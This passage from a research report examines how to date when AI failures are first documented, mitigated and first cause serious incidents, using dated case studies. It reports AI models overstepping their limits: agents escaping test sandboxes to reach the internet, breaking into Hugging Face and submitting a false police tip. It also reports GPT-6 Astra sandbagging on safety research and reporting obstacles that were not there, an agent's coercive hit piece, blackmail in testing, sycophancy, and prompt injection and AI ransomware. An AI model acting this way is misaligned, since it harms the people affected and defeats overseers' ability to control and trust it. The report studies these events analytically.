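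On balance, the test was a fair warning that agents can turn on people who obstruct them, though it was poor evidence about this particular agent. The broader rule, however, must also cover older cases, such as the early chatbot that threatened to expose a user, and these could move the documentation date back well before 2025.

Shambaugh at first called the AI agent's attack on him "ineffectual". In a second post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he called it effective, because about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side. The maintainers still did not merge the agent's code, and they later decided that the improvement was not worth having. A writer for the Casualty Actuarial Society described the episode as "agentic cyberbullying" and thought that Shambaugh had lost a great deal of privacy by coming forward.

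Unlike the test, this harmed a real person. But no injury, lost job or financial loss was reported, so most plausible thresholds for a serious incident would exclude it. If it is excluded, the 265 days measure only the time to a first known harm. The lead time to a serious coercion incident is then still unknown, and it is censored unless a worse case has already occurred.

### When companies find out and when they tell

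The matplotlib attack was public from the start, but failures in a company's own tests can go unnoticed for months even when the logs record them completely.

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* gives the time and the text of the tip, in which the sender claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page had not described a suspect. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that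 the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

The police website marked Claude's false homicide tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). Anthropic published its report on 9 October. By then the company had also briefed the White House and notified the other government agencies involved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

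Anthropic's transcripts and the website's files both recorded the tip on the first night, but nobody at Anthropic or the website recognised it for 72 days. Raw logs like these are very good evidence of when an event happened. They do not count as first documentation, because they record what the model did without describing a failure. Documentation began when somebody read the transcript and saw what was wrong.

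The October report covered other cases. In one, Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation. In another, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after the form's practice copy failed to load. Anthropic classified most of them as "persistence", in which the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping.

The date on which a company finds such cases depends heavily on when it looks. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests (Fortune, 2026). Starting on 23 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet. The earliest incidents dated from April. A wider search covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.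 A cluster of discovery dates in one summer may therefore be due more to increased searching than to more frequent failures.

OpenAI's study of GPT-6 Astra shows a delay of about 11 weeks between finding a failure and publishing it. On 20 August 2026, staff noticed that the model was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One researcher's project stalled for days until they switched to another model. The company's monitors did not flag most of the sessions where this happened, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI then tested the model on matched coding tasks. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the work looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like ordinary capabilities research. OpenAI published the results on 4 November.

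The model went on sale on 3 September, two weeks after the first complaints. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, reported that OpenAI warned at the launch that the model was more likely to disguise its reasoning. That warning might count as documentation under a broad identity rule, but it would not under a rule about unannounced loss of effort.

| Case (2026) | Event | Found by the company | Made public | Event to finding | Finding to publication |
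|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude reaches the internet from security tests | from April | 23 July | 30 July | 84 to 113 days for the earliest | 7 days |
| Claude's false tip to police | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October | 72 days | 11 days |
| GPT-6 Astra's hidden loss of effort | unknown | 20 August | 4 November | unknown | 76 days |
| OpenAI research model reaches a public chatbot | 20 September | 20 September | 25 September | 15 minutes | 5 days |

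In the last case, a monitor caught a model that was supposed to be working offline. Comparing this case with the false tip suggests that how long a failure goes unnoticed depends less on the failure itself than on whether anyone is monitoring for it. The table contains only cases that companies chose to disclose. An expert cited in Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* suspects that leading developers have had other cases that remain undetected or unpublished.

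### Records that surface later

Companies sometimes publish internal dates, as OpenAI did in its account of the GPT-4o sycophancy update. Other dates become public against the company's wishes, often years later.

Lawsuits are probably the best source, because courts in many countries can order a company to hand over dated messages and reports. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attacks, and OpenAI calls the case meritless. If the parties get as far as exchanging documents, the filings could show when staff first saw models trying to leave their test environments. But the filings could stay sealed, or the parties could settle first.

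A leaked document can be just as precise, but whoever leaks it chooses what to include, and an outsider may have no way to check the date. Former employees can describe things that nobody wrote down. The O'Reilly article recounts an example from its author's internship at Bell Labs in 1977. Somebody in the payphone group worked out how to count the money that callers had lost on failed calls, and the manager told everyone that the conversation had never happened, since regulators might have demanded the money. A search of the company's files would not find that discovery, because the only record is a recollection published almost half a century later, which is precise enough to establish the year but not the day.

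Company records disclosed in lawsuits can move the documentation date earlier, and sometimes the mitigation or incident date too. But people usually sue after harm, so these records mostly cover failures that hurt somebody. If a study mixes these failures with others, there will seem to have been more warning of the harmful ones, simply because their histories were searched more thoroughly.

### Whether an unpublished report counts

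An internal report should count as documentation if the question is how long the developer had to act, because a company can start repairing a failure once its own files describe it clearly, whether or not anyone else knows. The report needs a trustworthy date and a description good enough for a colleague to recognise the next case, so a complaint that the model "seems off today" would not qualify.

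An internal report should not count when the question is how much warning people outside the company had. Neither the Philadelphia police nor a rival company with the same flaw in its product could have used a document they had never seen.

It is sensible to record the internal and public dates separately, because mixing them can make the time to mitigation negative. Anthropic told the police that it had shut down the testing process behind the false tip, so the shutdown happened between 28 September and its meeting with them on 8 October. If only public records count and the report of 9 October is the first to describe the failure, the time to mitigation is between −11 and −1 days. With the internal date, it is between zero and 10 days.

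The public date is safer for comparing many failures because it is available for nearly all of them, while internal dates are known only when a company disclosed them or failed to keep them private. In the coercion case, the matplotlib attack came 265 days after the public date. The internal date is unknown, but if Anthropic first saw the blackmail while testing Opus 4, after 1 March 2025, the interval was at most 347 days.

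## Defence papers and product changes as evidence of first mitigation

The first response to a known failure may be a research paper, a software update, a new rule for users or a law. Any of these could count as the first mitigation, and they can be years apart. For sycophancy, the date of first mitigation ranges from two months before the first documentation to nearly three years after it, depending on the criteria used.

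### What dates each stage

| Stage | Record that dates it | Why the date can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Earliest version of the paper or post | Nobody may ever use the idea |
| Shipped in one product | Release notes, system card or the developer's own account | Quiet changes may leave no record |
| Widely deployed | The same records from several developers, or user numbers | "Widely" means little without a threshold |
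| Shown to work independently | Report of an outside test, with and without the measure | The measure may have worked long before the test |
| Product withdrawn | Retirement notice | People may still reach the model by another route |
| Usage rule | Archived terms of use | Users may ignore it |
| Vendor policy | Archived versions of the policy | The company may already have acted this way |
| Law | Official text, with dates of passage and application | Nobody may enforce it yet |

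Product records are often published after the changes they describe. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to help it respond to people in distress, but the *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which reports on the change, came out on 27 October. Using the document's date would put the mitigation 24 days late.

Researchers can date a partial fix, but they need to note beside the date how much the fix reduced the failure and for whom. Those who require a minimum reduction, such as half, should set it before looking at the results.

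If a developer reverses a fix, the date of the first mitigation stays the same, but the protection also has an end date. A margin measured from a fix that nobody was using on the day of the incident overstates how well people were protected.

### Sycophancy research in 2022 and 2023

Accounts of sycophancy usually start with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, by Perez and colleagues, which the reference list of *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) dates to December 2022. Perez and colleagues told Anthropic's internal models what the user thought about subjects such as politics and philosophy, then asked the models for their opinions. Larger models repeated the user's opinion more often. Training on human feedback, in which a model learns to write answers that people prefer, did not reduce this tendency and sometimes increased it.

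In August 2023, Wei, Huang and colleagues confirmed the effect of size in Google's models and proposed a remedy in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. To teach a model that the truth of a claim does not depend on who believes it, they turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets, such as a film review marked as positive, into true or false claims. They added an invented professor who agreed or disagreed with each claim, and trained the model to give the right answer either way. They left out claims that the model could not judge even without the professor, because training on those would only have taught it to guess.

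The remedy partly worked. On questions with no correct answer, the retrained models sided with the user between 4.7% and 10.0% less often. The larger models had tended to agree with users who endorsed false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. After retraining, they almost always disagreed, but the smallest model agreed with every false sum.

This paper shows when the remedy was proposed and when its inventors tested it on research models, but not when it was added to a product. In a footnote, Wei and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT and Google's Bard had shown no significant sycophancy in preliminary experiments.

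Two months later, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported sycophancy in all five of the released assistants it tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The assistants also praised a poem or an argument more if the user claimed to like it. These results may conflict with the footnote simply because the tests were different.

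If Sharma and colleagues' paper is the first documentation in released assistants, the remedy came 31 to 91 days before it. However, Wei and colleagues cite an earlier record, a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which ChatGPT abandoned correct solutions when users challenged them. Counting predictions as documentation would move the date back further, because Sharma and colleagues credit Cotra with suggesting in 2021 that training on human judgements could produce answers that appeal to raters but are wrong.

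It is also unsettled whether sycophancy is a single failure. Agreeing with a user's politics, giving way to a challenge and overpraising a poem may have different causes. The 2026 papers cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) include *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* and *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* Under a narrow identity rule, which treats each kind of sycophancy as a separate failure, Wei and colleagues' remedy would count as a mitigation only for the kinds they tested.

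### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first blog post on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared late on 29 April, according to VentureBeat (2025), two days after the prompt change. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not announced the faulty update proactively and that its release notes contained too little detail, so the notes would have been little help in dating the update.

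Research on sycophancy had been public for more than two years by then, but OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. The new version did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI released the update anyway because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release. The promise shows only what OpenAI intended, so the date of the mitigation would be that of the first release it actually checked in this way.

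The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably contributed to the problem. Sharma and colleagues had pointed to a similar cause 18 months earlier. In 15,000 pairs of answers from one of Anthropic's datasets, people were somewhat more likely to prefer the answer that matched the user's beliefs, all else being equal. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) suggests that this pressure is inconsistent. In three datasets, it found that ties were common and that the strongest preferences for agreement often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A fix aimed only at user ratings might therefore leave much of the sycophancy in place.

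The patch of 27 April is the earliest product change against sycophancy with a clear date, but there were probably earlier ones. OpenAI writes that its main reward signal had been limiting sycophancy until the update weakened it. It doesn't say when that began or whether the signal was designed to do so. Anthropic reports that it began testing Claude for sycophancy in 2022, before the model's first public release, and has steadily refined its training since. The first shipped mitigation therefore dates from 27 April at the latest.

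### Tests of later models

The rollback undid the faulty update, but sycophancy remained. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025 and was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except o3.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published on 7 August 2025, describes a more thorough fix. OpenAI graded the model's answers for sycophancy and used the grades as a reward in training. On OpenAI's own test, where lower is better, the standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052, 64% lower than the latest GPT-4o's 0.145. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. OpenAI notes that changing a system prompt has less effect than changing the training, so the April patch was probably the weaker measure.

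Anthropic's sycophancy results from late 2025 depended heavily on the test. In simulated conversations, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1. Anthropic then asked the new models to continue older real conversations from partway through, some of them already sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, which some users might find excessive.

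Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (April 2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from ordinary use in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic used the patterns it found to write training examples for Claude Opus 4.7. In a stress test, that model's sycophancy rate on relationship questions was half that of Opus 4.6. The company does not claim that the new examples caused the improvement, because many other things changed between the two models.

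A fix can also go too far. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more often discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

Almost all of these figures come from developers testing their own models, and developers do not always repeat the same tests. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August system card for ChatGPT's new default models, lists sections on hallucinations and mental health but none on sycophancy. Anthropic compared its models with competitors' in November 2025 but did not test one product before and after a fix. A table on a benchmark website, Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100*, lists a higher rate for GPT-5.2 (53%) than for GPT-4o (34%), though a second-hand table is weak evidence that the fix failed.

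### The mitigation lag under each stage

The time to mitigation, or mitigation lag, can be measured from either of two documentation dates. The starting date is December 2022 if findings on research models count, or October 2023 if documentation requires a broad test of released assistants.

| Stage | Earliest dated record found | Lag from December 2022 | Lag from October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
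| Remedy proposed | Wei and colleagues, August 2023 | 8 months | −2 months |
| Emergency patch in one product | ChatGPT, 27 April 2025 | 28 months | 18 months |
| Training fix in one product | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 32 months | 22 months |
| Training fixes at two leading developers | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 35 months | 25 months |
| Independent test before and after a fix | None found | Unknown | Unknown |

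The row for two developers uses only one possible definition of wide deployment. If the threshold were instead based on the number of users, the April 2025 patch would have met it immediately, because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Technical work accounted for little of the lag. Wei and colleagues' retraining took between 20 minutes and six hours, depending on the model, although adapting it to a commercial product would have taken longer. OpenAI patched ChatGPT within three days of starting to release the faulty update, and the training fix followed about 15 weeks after the release began. This suggests that for most of the 28 months before the patch, developers lacked a reason to treat sycophancy as urgent.

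The choice of stage could also change whether the first mitigation came before or after the first serious incident. If one of the deaths linked to chatbots counts as a serious sycophancy incident and happened in 2024, it came after the proposal but before the patch.

Withdrawal is harder to place in the table. The rollback withdrew one faulty version on 28 and 29 April 2025, and its purpose was clear. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI then removed GPT-4o altogether when it launched GPT-5 in August, but restored it within 24 hours after paying customers complained. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them preferred the model's conversational style and warmth.

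OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 probably doesn't count as a mitigation, because reducing sycophancy was not among the company's stated reasons. Those were that newer models had improved and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The retirement was also incomplete, because developers can still use the model through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. If the retirement did count, the lag from December 2022 would be 38 months.

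The same question of purpose applies to usage rules. Anthropic restricts its Claude app to adults because younger users are at greater risk of harm from chatbots. That rule may reduce the damage from sycophancy without making the model less sycophantic.

### When companies invite reports of an attack

For failures that are also security weaknesses, a company's first public step may be to invite outsiders to report them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, used companies' policies on such reports to study how they respond. They examined 264 AI companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and found no way to report a weakness at 96 of them. Only 48 had policies that explicitly mentioned AI weaknesses. They compared archived versions of those 48 companies' policies and found 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and 2025.

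The longest gap in the study is for model extraction, in which an attacker copies a private model by sending it many queries and learning from the answers. The first academic paper to demonstrate the attack came out in 2016. In 2023, Google and Microsoft became the first companies to say they would accept reports of it. The gap is about seven years, but it could be anywhere from six to eight because the study gives only the years.

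However, the gap doesn't show that model extraction went undefended until 2023. Accepting reports of a weakness is not the same as fixing it, and a company may have had technical protections long before it changed its policy. An older policy could also have covered the attack in general terms. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has patched flaws involving prompt injection although its policy does not mention AI. Piao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that they could not observe internal testing or private reward programmes.

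Some of the archive dates also need checking. The study dates a note on prompt injection in the policy of Asana, which makes work management software, to June 2020 in one section and March 2020 in another. Both dates are more than two years before September 2022, when researchers first documented and named the attack, according to *Quantifying the Governance Lag* (Wedd, 2026). Either Asana used the phrase in another sense in 2020, or the note belongs to a later version of the page.

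Policies like these are unlikely to help date a mitigation for sycophancy, because most companies that mention problems with a model's answers do not accept reports of them. Only one of the seven policies that mention hallucinations accepts reports of them, and only three of the eleven that mention jailbreaks accept reports of those. OpenAI argues that such problems are not separate flaws that it can fix directly.

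### The Governance Lag Index

Responses from governments are the subject of the Governance Lag Index, a dataset from Failure-First, a project on the safety of embodied AI (AI that controls robots, vehicles and other machines). It gives each failure up to four timestamps:

- T_doc, when somebody first documented the failure publicly
- T_framework, when a non-binding framework, such as official guidance or an industry standard, first acknowledged it
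- T_enact, when a binding law covered it
- T_enforce, when an enforcement body became able to act on it

The index is the sum of the three intervals:

GLI = (T_framework − T_doc) + (T_enact − T_framework) + (T_enforce − T_enact) = T_enforce − T_doc

The two middle dates cancel out, so an error in either of them moves time from one stage to another without changing the total.

The dataset covers 90 events from 2013 to early 2026, but only nine have a complete interval. Those intervals range from 65 to 3,008 days, with a median of 2,032 days, or about 5.6 years.

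The median is not a good estimate of how long enforcement usually takes to follow an AI failure, because it leaves out the 81 events that have not reached that stage and rests on only nine cases, which vary widely. The choice of events also reflects the project's own interests, since 69 of the 90 concern embodied AI. Four of the nine complete intervals come from self-driving vehicles. The totals are also slightly inconsistent. Failure-First reports that 63 of the 69 embodied AI events have no enforcement date, which leaves six, but only four have a complete interval.

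The 65-day minimum does not fit the index's definition of T_enforce. It runs from a near-miss between a Waymo self-driving car and a school bus to a recall by the US road safety regulator. The regulator already had authority over such vehicles, so the interval should be negative. The 65 days measure how quickly the regulator used that authority.

The definition of first documentation varies as well. Failure-First's summary accepts papers, blog posts and entries in vulnerability databases. Wedd's working paper requires a peer-reviewed publication or an entry in a standard vulnerability database, but dates prompt injection from a preprint. For the same failure, Failure-First counts 873 days from documentation to "enactment", ending in February 2025. That is when the relevant parts of the EU's AI Act began to apply, although the Act became law in 2024.

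The comparisons with other industries are unfair to AI. Wedd gives a lag of about 4.5 months for aviation, from the first fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in October 2018 to its worldwide grounding in March 2019. That lag is measured from a disaster, while the lag for AI is measured from the first description of a weakness, which may not have hurt anyone yet. Failure-First's summary instead compares the AI median with the one to three years it takes to approve a new type of aircraft, which is not a response to a failure.

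Wedd is the sole author of the working paper and calls the index a proposed metric that needs further validation. The project also sells related services, which gives it some interest in finding large gaps. The four-stage division is still useful because it separates voluntary guidance from enforceable rules.

Four events have a negative interval between documentation and framework because general guidance on AI risks existed before the specific attack. Failure-First doubts that this guidance offered any real protection. If it offered none, a stricter identity rule would leave the framework date blank until guidance addressed the attack itself.

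## Incident databases as evidence of first incident

The easiest place to look for a failure's first serious incident is an incident database, which researchers can search by keyword and sort by date. But the earliest date in the results may be that of a news report or lawsuit that came months after the harm. The earliest entry may also describe a laboratory demonstration that hurt nobody.

### What the date on an entry means

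The AI Incident Database (AIID) grew out of a list of links. According to its *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant took search terms from those links, went through the first three pages of Google results, and left out cases that were hypothetical, academic or harmless. Anyone can now submit a report. If the report concerns an event already in the database, editors attach it to the existing entry, even if it is about a lawsuit or recall long afterwards. Otherwise they open a new entry.

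Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to use the first of these dates that they can establish:

1. the day the harmful event occurred
2. the day harm first occurred in an ongoing episode
3. the earliest identifiable event in a connected series
4. the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation
5. the first public report of harm
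6. the publication date of the report on which the editors based the entry

The same date field can hold the day of an injury, a court filing or a newspaper article. Editors who fall back on a lawsuit or recall date should explain this in a note, which is worth reading before using the date. Older entries may not follow the guide's ranking, because this version dates from 1 October 2026 and applies by default to new work.

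The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* lists a "Reporting Lag" view, which shows the gap between each incident's date and the publication of its first report. These lags will tend to be too short, because the lag is zero when editors don't know the event date and use the first report's date instead. For example, Claude's false murder tip became public 83 days after the model sent it. If Anthropic had published the story without the date of the tip, the view would have shown no lag.

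The lag can also look too long, because editors choose the report that best supports an entry and may leave out an earlier one. For both reasons, a researcher can't correct an uncertain incident date by subtracting the database's average lag.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs an AI incident monitor that uses software instead of editors. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then label each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard or neither. If articles about the same event suggest different labels, the system uses the most common one. To avoid duplicates, the system finds the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one, and a language model judges whether any of them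 should be grouped with it.

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. Later articles probably become a separate event, so a trial in 2026 over an injury in 2024 could appear as a new incident in 2026. This matters little if the monitor also lists the injury. But if no newspaper covered the injury at the time, the trial may be the only entry. The date shown on an entry seems to follow the news coverage, but the methodology doesn't define it.

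Before November 2024 the monitor used an older classifier, and the OECD is now relabelling those entries. In tests described in the OECD's *Event Registry data*, 89% of the cases the classifier flagged were real incidents, and it found 90% of the incidents in the test set. But 245 of the 339 test examples were incidents, and incidents are much rarer in ordinary news, so in use a larger share of the flagged cases were probably false alarms.

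*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) as a collection compiled by hand from public sources. Because AIAAIC covers controversies as well as incidents, an entry need not involve any harm. The paper's comparison of databases doesn't cover AIAAIC's date field, so it is safest to treat an AIAAIC date as the latest possible date until the underlying sources confirm it.

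The MIT AI Incident Tracker reclassifies AIID's records by cause, type of risk and severity. Researchers can use it to filter the records, but if it gives the same first incident as AIID, that isn't independent confirmation.

| Database | How it finds cases | How it merges reports | What the date means |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Editors review submitted reports | Editors keep one entry per event | The harm if known, otherwise a filing or publication |
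| OECD monitor | Language models sort news stories | Software compares summaries | Undefined, apparently close to the news coverage |
| AIAAIC | People select from public sources | Not covered in Kumar and colleagues' comparison | Needs checking entry by entry |
| MIT tracker | Uses AIID's records | As in AIID | Presumably as in AIID |

AIID and the OECD also define "incident" differently. AIID includes near harms, such as a voice-cloning scam that a bank employee stops just before the victim transfers the money, while the OECD requires actual harm. AIID files unexploited weaknesses separately as "issues", which roughly correspond to the OECD's "hazards". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the example of an image classifier's vulnerability to altered street signs, which stays an issue until somebody exploits it.

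This separation isn't complete. AIID lists the boat that drove in circles in CoastRunners as Incident 65, although it harmed nobody outside the game. Someone who searches the database for the first reward hacking incident without reading the entry could take this 2016 video game case as the answer.

### Harms without a clear beginning

Some harms are hard to date even with good records. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, false fraud accusations put a severe financial burden on families, many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned. Paeth and colleagues use the case to show that an incident can have no clear start or end, since the damage to a family continues long after the accusation.

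The start of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal could defensibly be dated to when the algorithm's discriminatory component first influenced a decision, when the first family was falsely accused, or when the first child was taken away. Under AIID's ranking, the date is that of the earliest documented discriminatory decision, which can move back if someone finds an older file. Paeth and colleagues' reference list gives 2018 for the database's entry on the scandal, Incident 101, and a cautious researcher would record this as "no later than 2018".

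The date also depends on whether the scandal counts as one incident or thousands. If it counts as one, the incident dates from the first wrongful decision and has the severity of the whole scandal. If each family's case is a separate incident, the first serious incident is the first case to pass the severity threshold, perhaps years later. A warning published between those two dates would have a negative lead time if the scandal is one incident and a positive lead time if each case is separate.

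Repeated events can also be hard to date individually. Paeth and colleagues note that reports and investigations often group accidents involving the same car model without the details needed to tell them apart. One AIID entry covers a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that opened after more than a dozen fatal accidents, so a researcher has to find the first death among those accidents rather than use the investigation's date.

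Disinformation campaigns are similar. AIID has entries for long-running Russian operations and a separate one for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady. Atherton and McGregor now explicitly allow separate entries for a campaign and an event within it if both are useful. The two entries can then have different dates without either being wrong.

Some harms have no identifiable first victim. One AIID entry records an allegation that YouTube recommended election fraud content disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. The harm, if real, was to public debate, and nobody can say when it became large enough to count.

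It may also be unclear whether AI caused the harm. AIID's editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Outsiders rarely know this, and Paeth and colleagues point out that even the developer's logs may be inadequate, corrupted or deleted. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to revise the entry and, if necessary, reclassify or remove it. An entry that one study treats as a failure's first incident may therefore be missing from the database when a later study is done.

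### Demonstrations and real harm in the Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry separates demonstrated capability from realised harm. It covers failures of AI agents and other autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and academic papers, and found 602 candidates. After merging 115 duplicates, they had 487 records, each supported by a web page and an exact quotation. They excluded another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a supporting source.

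Even a successful attack on a live product counts as a demonstration if it affected nobody. The registry classes EchoLeak, an email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, as demonstrated, although a paper on it has "real-world" in its title. It classes a July 2025 incident at the software company Replit as realised because a coding agent reportedly deleted a live database.

| How the case became public | Records | Realised harm | No realised harm |
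|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in the wild | 110 | 92 | 18 |
| Safety failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 | 5 |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 199 | 2 | 197 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 83 |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 303 |

Realised harm occurs in 179 of the 202 records in the top two groups (89%), but in only 5 of the 285 in the bottom two (2%). The overall figure of 38% therefore depends mostly on how many records of each kind the registry contains, and Kumar and colleagues warn against reading it as the risk of using an agent.

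Counting demonstrations together with realised harms tends to make the first incident look earlier. Adding records can make the earliest date earlier but never later, and the added dates are likely to be early because researchers often publish an attack before criminals use it. In the registry, 62% of records involve no realised harm. For a failure with that mix of records, the earliest record would involve no realised harm 62% of the time even if demonstrations and harms came in random order.

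Mistakenly counting a demonstration as an incident can reduce the lead time to zero. Suppose researchers demonstrate an attack in June 2025 and the first victim loses money in March 2026, a lead time of nine months. If the demonstration counts as both the first documentation and the first incident, it looks as if nobody had any warning.

It is better to filter records by what happened to people than by who reported it, because excluding every research record would remove five that did involve harm. In one demonstration, code controlled by the researchers ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part. In another case, somebody used an exposed release token, a credential for publishing software, to publish an unauthorised version of a package.

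The registry is limited as a source of dates because it is organised by when events became public, and some of those dates are imprecise. Realised harm is also a much lower threshold than a serious incident, and too few records state the financial loss for researchers to filter by it. A second reviewer checked every label but could see the first person's choices, so the check provides little evidence about whether two people working separately would agree.

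The selection of cases also affects the measured rate of harm. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, one security research website was the first source for 75, none of which involved realised harm. Excluding them raises the share with realised harm from 24% to 31%. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could influence what they collected and how they labelled it.

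### A mistaken first: PromptLock

Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. In August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program used a language model to write its attack scripts as it ran. ESET's press release is dated 27 August, but *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* (Tom's Hardware) dates the claim to 26 August.

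PromptLock had no known victims. A team at New York University had built it to show that a language model could carry out a whole ransomware attack, and ESET had found a sample on VirusTotal, a website that analyses suspicious files. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* reports that ESET learned of the sample's origin two days after its announcement. ESET's public correction is dated 3 September, about a week after the announcement.

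The original press release's headline was more misleading than its text, which already described PromptLock as a proof of concept. A careful reader could therefore have rejected it as a first incident on the day of the release. Even after the correction, ESET maintained that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. They may be the first such software, but they don't count as an incident without a victim.

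The OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) is dated 2 September and correctly records that no harm had occurred. ESET's announcement came about a week earlier, and the sample was uploaded before that, which suggests that the OECD's monitor dates entries by their news coverage.

The OECD's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), dated 1 July, is a better candidate for the first incident. It describes an AI agent that broke in through a known software flaw, stole credentials, and encrypted or deleted records in a working database without human help. If the failure mode is ransomware in which a language model runs the attack, counting PromptLock as an incident would date the first one 309 days too early. Correctly treating PromptLock as a demonstrated capability gives a lead time of 309 days, if nobody described the failure earlier and the JADEPUFFER entry's date is right. This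 figure is provisional because an AI model wrote the entry's summary and the attack could have happened before the coverage.

If the failure mode is defined more broadly as any use of AI in ransomware attacks, a real attack may have come before the PromptLock prototype. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* reported in 2025 that criminals were already using AI to encrypt files and extort victims.

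The JADEPUFFER attacks also show that one attacker can produce several entries. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Launches Ransomware Attacks to Destroy AI Models* (2026), dated 20 July, describes the same attacker using new ransomware against AI model files and training data. Someone who searched only for attacks on AI models might find this entry and miss the one from 1 July.

### Searching public posts for scheming

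Databases built from news reports are likely to miss failures that make poor news stories. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) instead searched the social network X for signs of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers don't share. They looked for posts that included an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation, because these might show what the system had actually done.

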